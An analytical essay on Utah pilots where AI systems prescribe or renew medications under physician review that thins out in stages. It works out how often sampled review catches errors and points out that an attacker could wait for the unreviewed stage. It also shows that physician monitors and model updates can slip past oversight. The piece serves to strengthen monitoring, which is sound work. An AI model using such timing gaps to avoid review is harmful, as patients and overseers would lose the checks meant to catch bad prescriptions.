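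Utah is testing a new AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments applied to the skin, with physician review that decreases in stages. Under the plan described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

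This design is sensible for errors that occur by chance. An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and will almost certainly appear among the next 500. An error that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the next 500. If the weekly sample contained 20 prescriptions, such an error would take an average of about 50 weeks to appear in it.

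The published stages do not account for a strategic attacker. Someone who found a way to obtain unsuitable prescriptions could wait until the third stage, when most prescriptions get no review. Drawing a random sample after the prescriptions go out would at least keep the attacker from knowing which ones a physician will check. The pilot also limits the possible harm, since the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments and does not handle severe acne. A review a few days later may be acceptable for an acne cream, but it would be too late to stop an attack that does its damage within hours.

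An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the schedule as real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. If 10% of renewals are sampled, each bad renewal has a 10% chance of being reviewed, and the chance of reviewing at least one reaches 90% only after 22 bad renewals.

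The physicians are imperfect monitors too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician usually disagreed with the request. Since either the AI or a reviewer could have been wrong in these cases, the number of disagreements does not measure the system's error rate.

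Neither schedule, as described, restarts when the model changes. In comments on the Doctronic pilot reported by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to make significant changes to a system already in use with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla's pilot, provides some protection by requiring a written amendment, signed by all parties, for changes to the approved proposal. A supplier's update to an underlying model could still change the error rate without changing the written procedure. If that happened after the first 600 patients, only the weekly sample would be used to check the new version. Counting patients from the latest update instead of the launch would give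 each version the same full review as the first.
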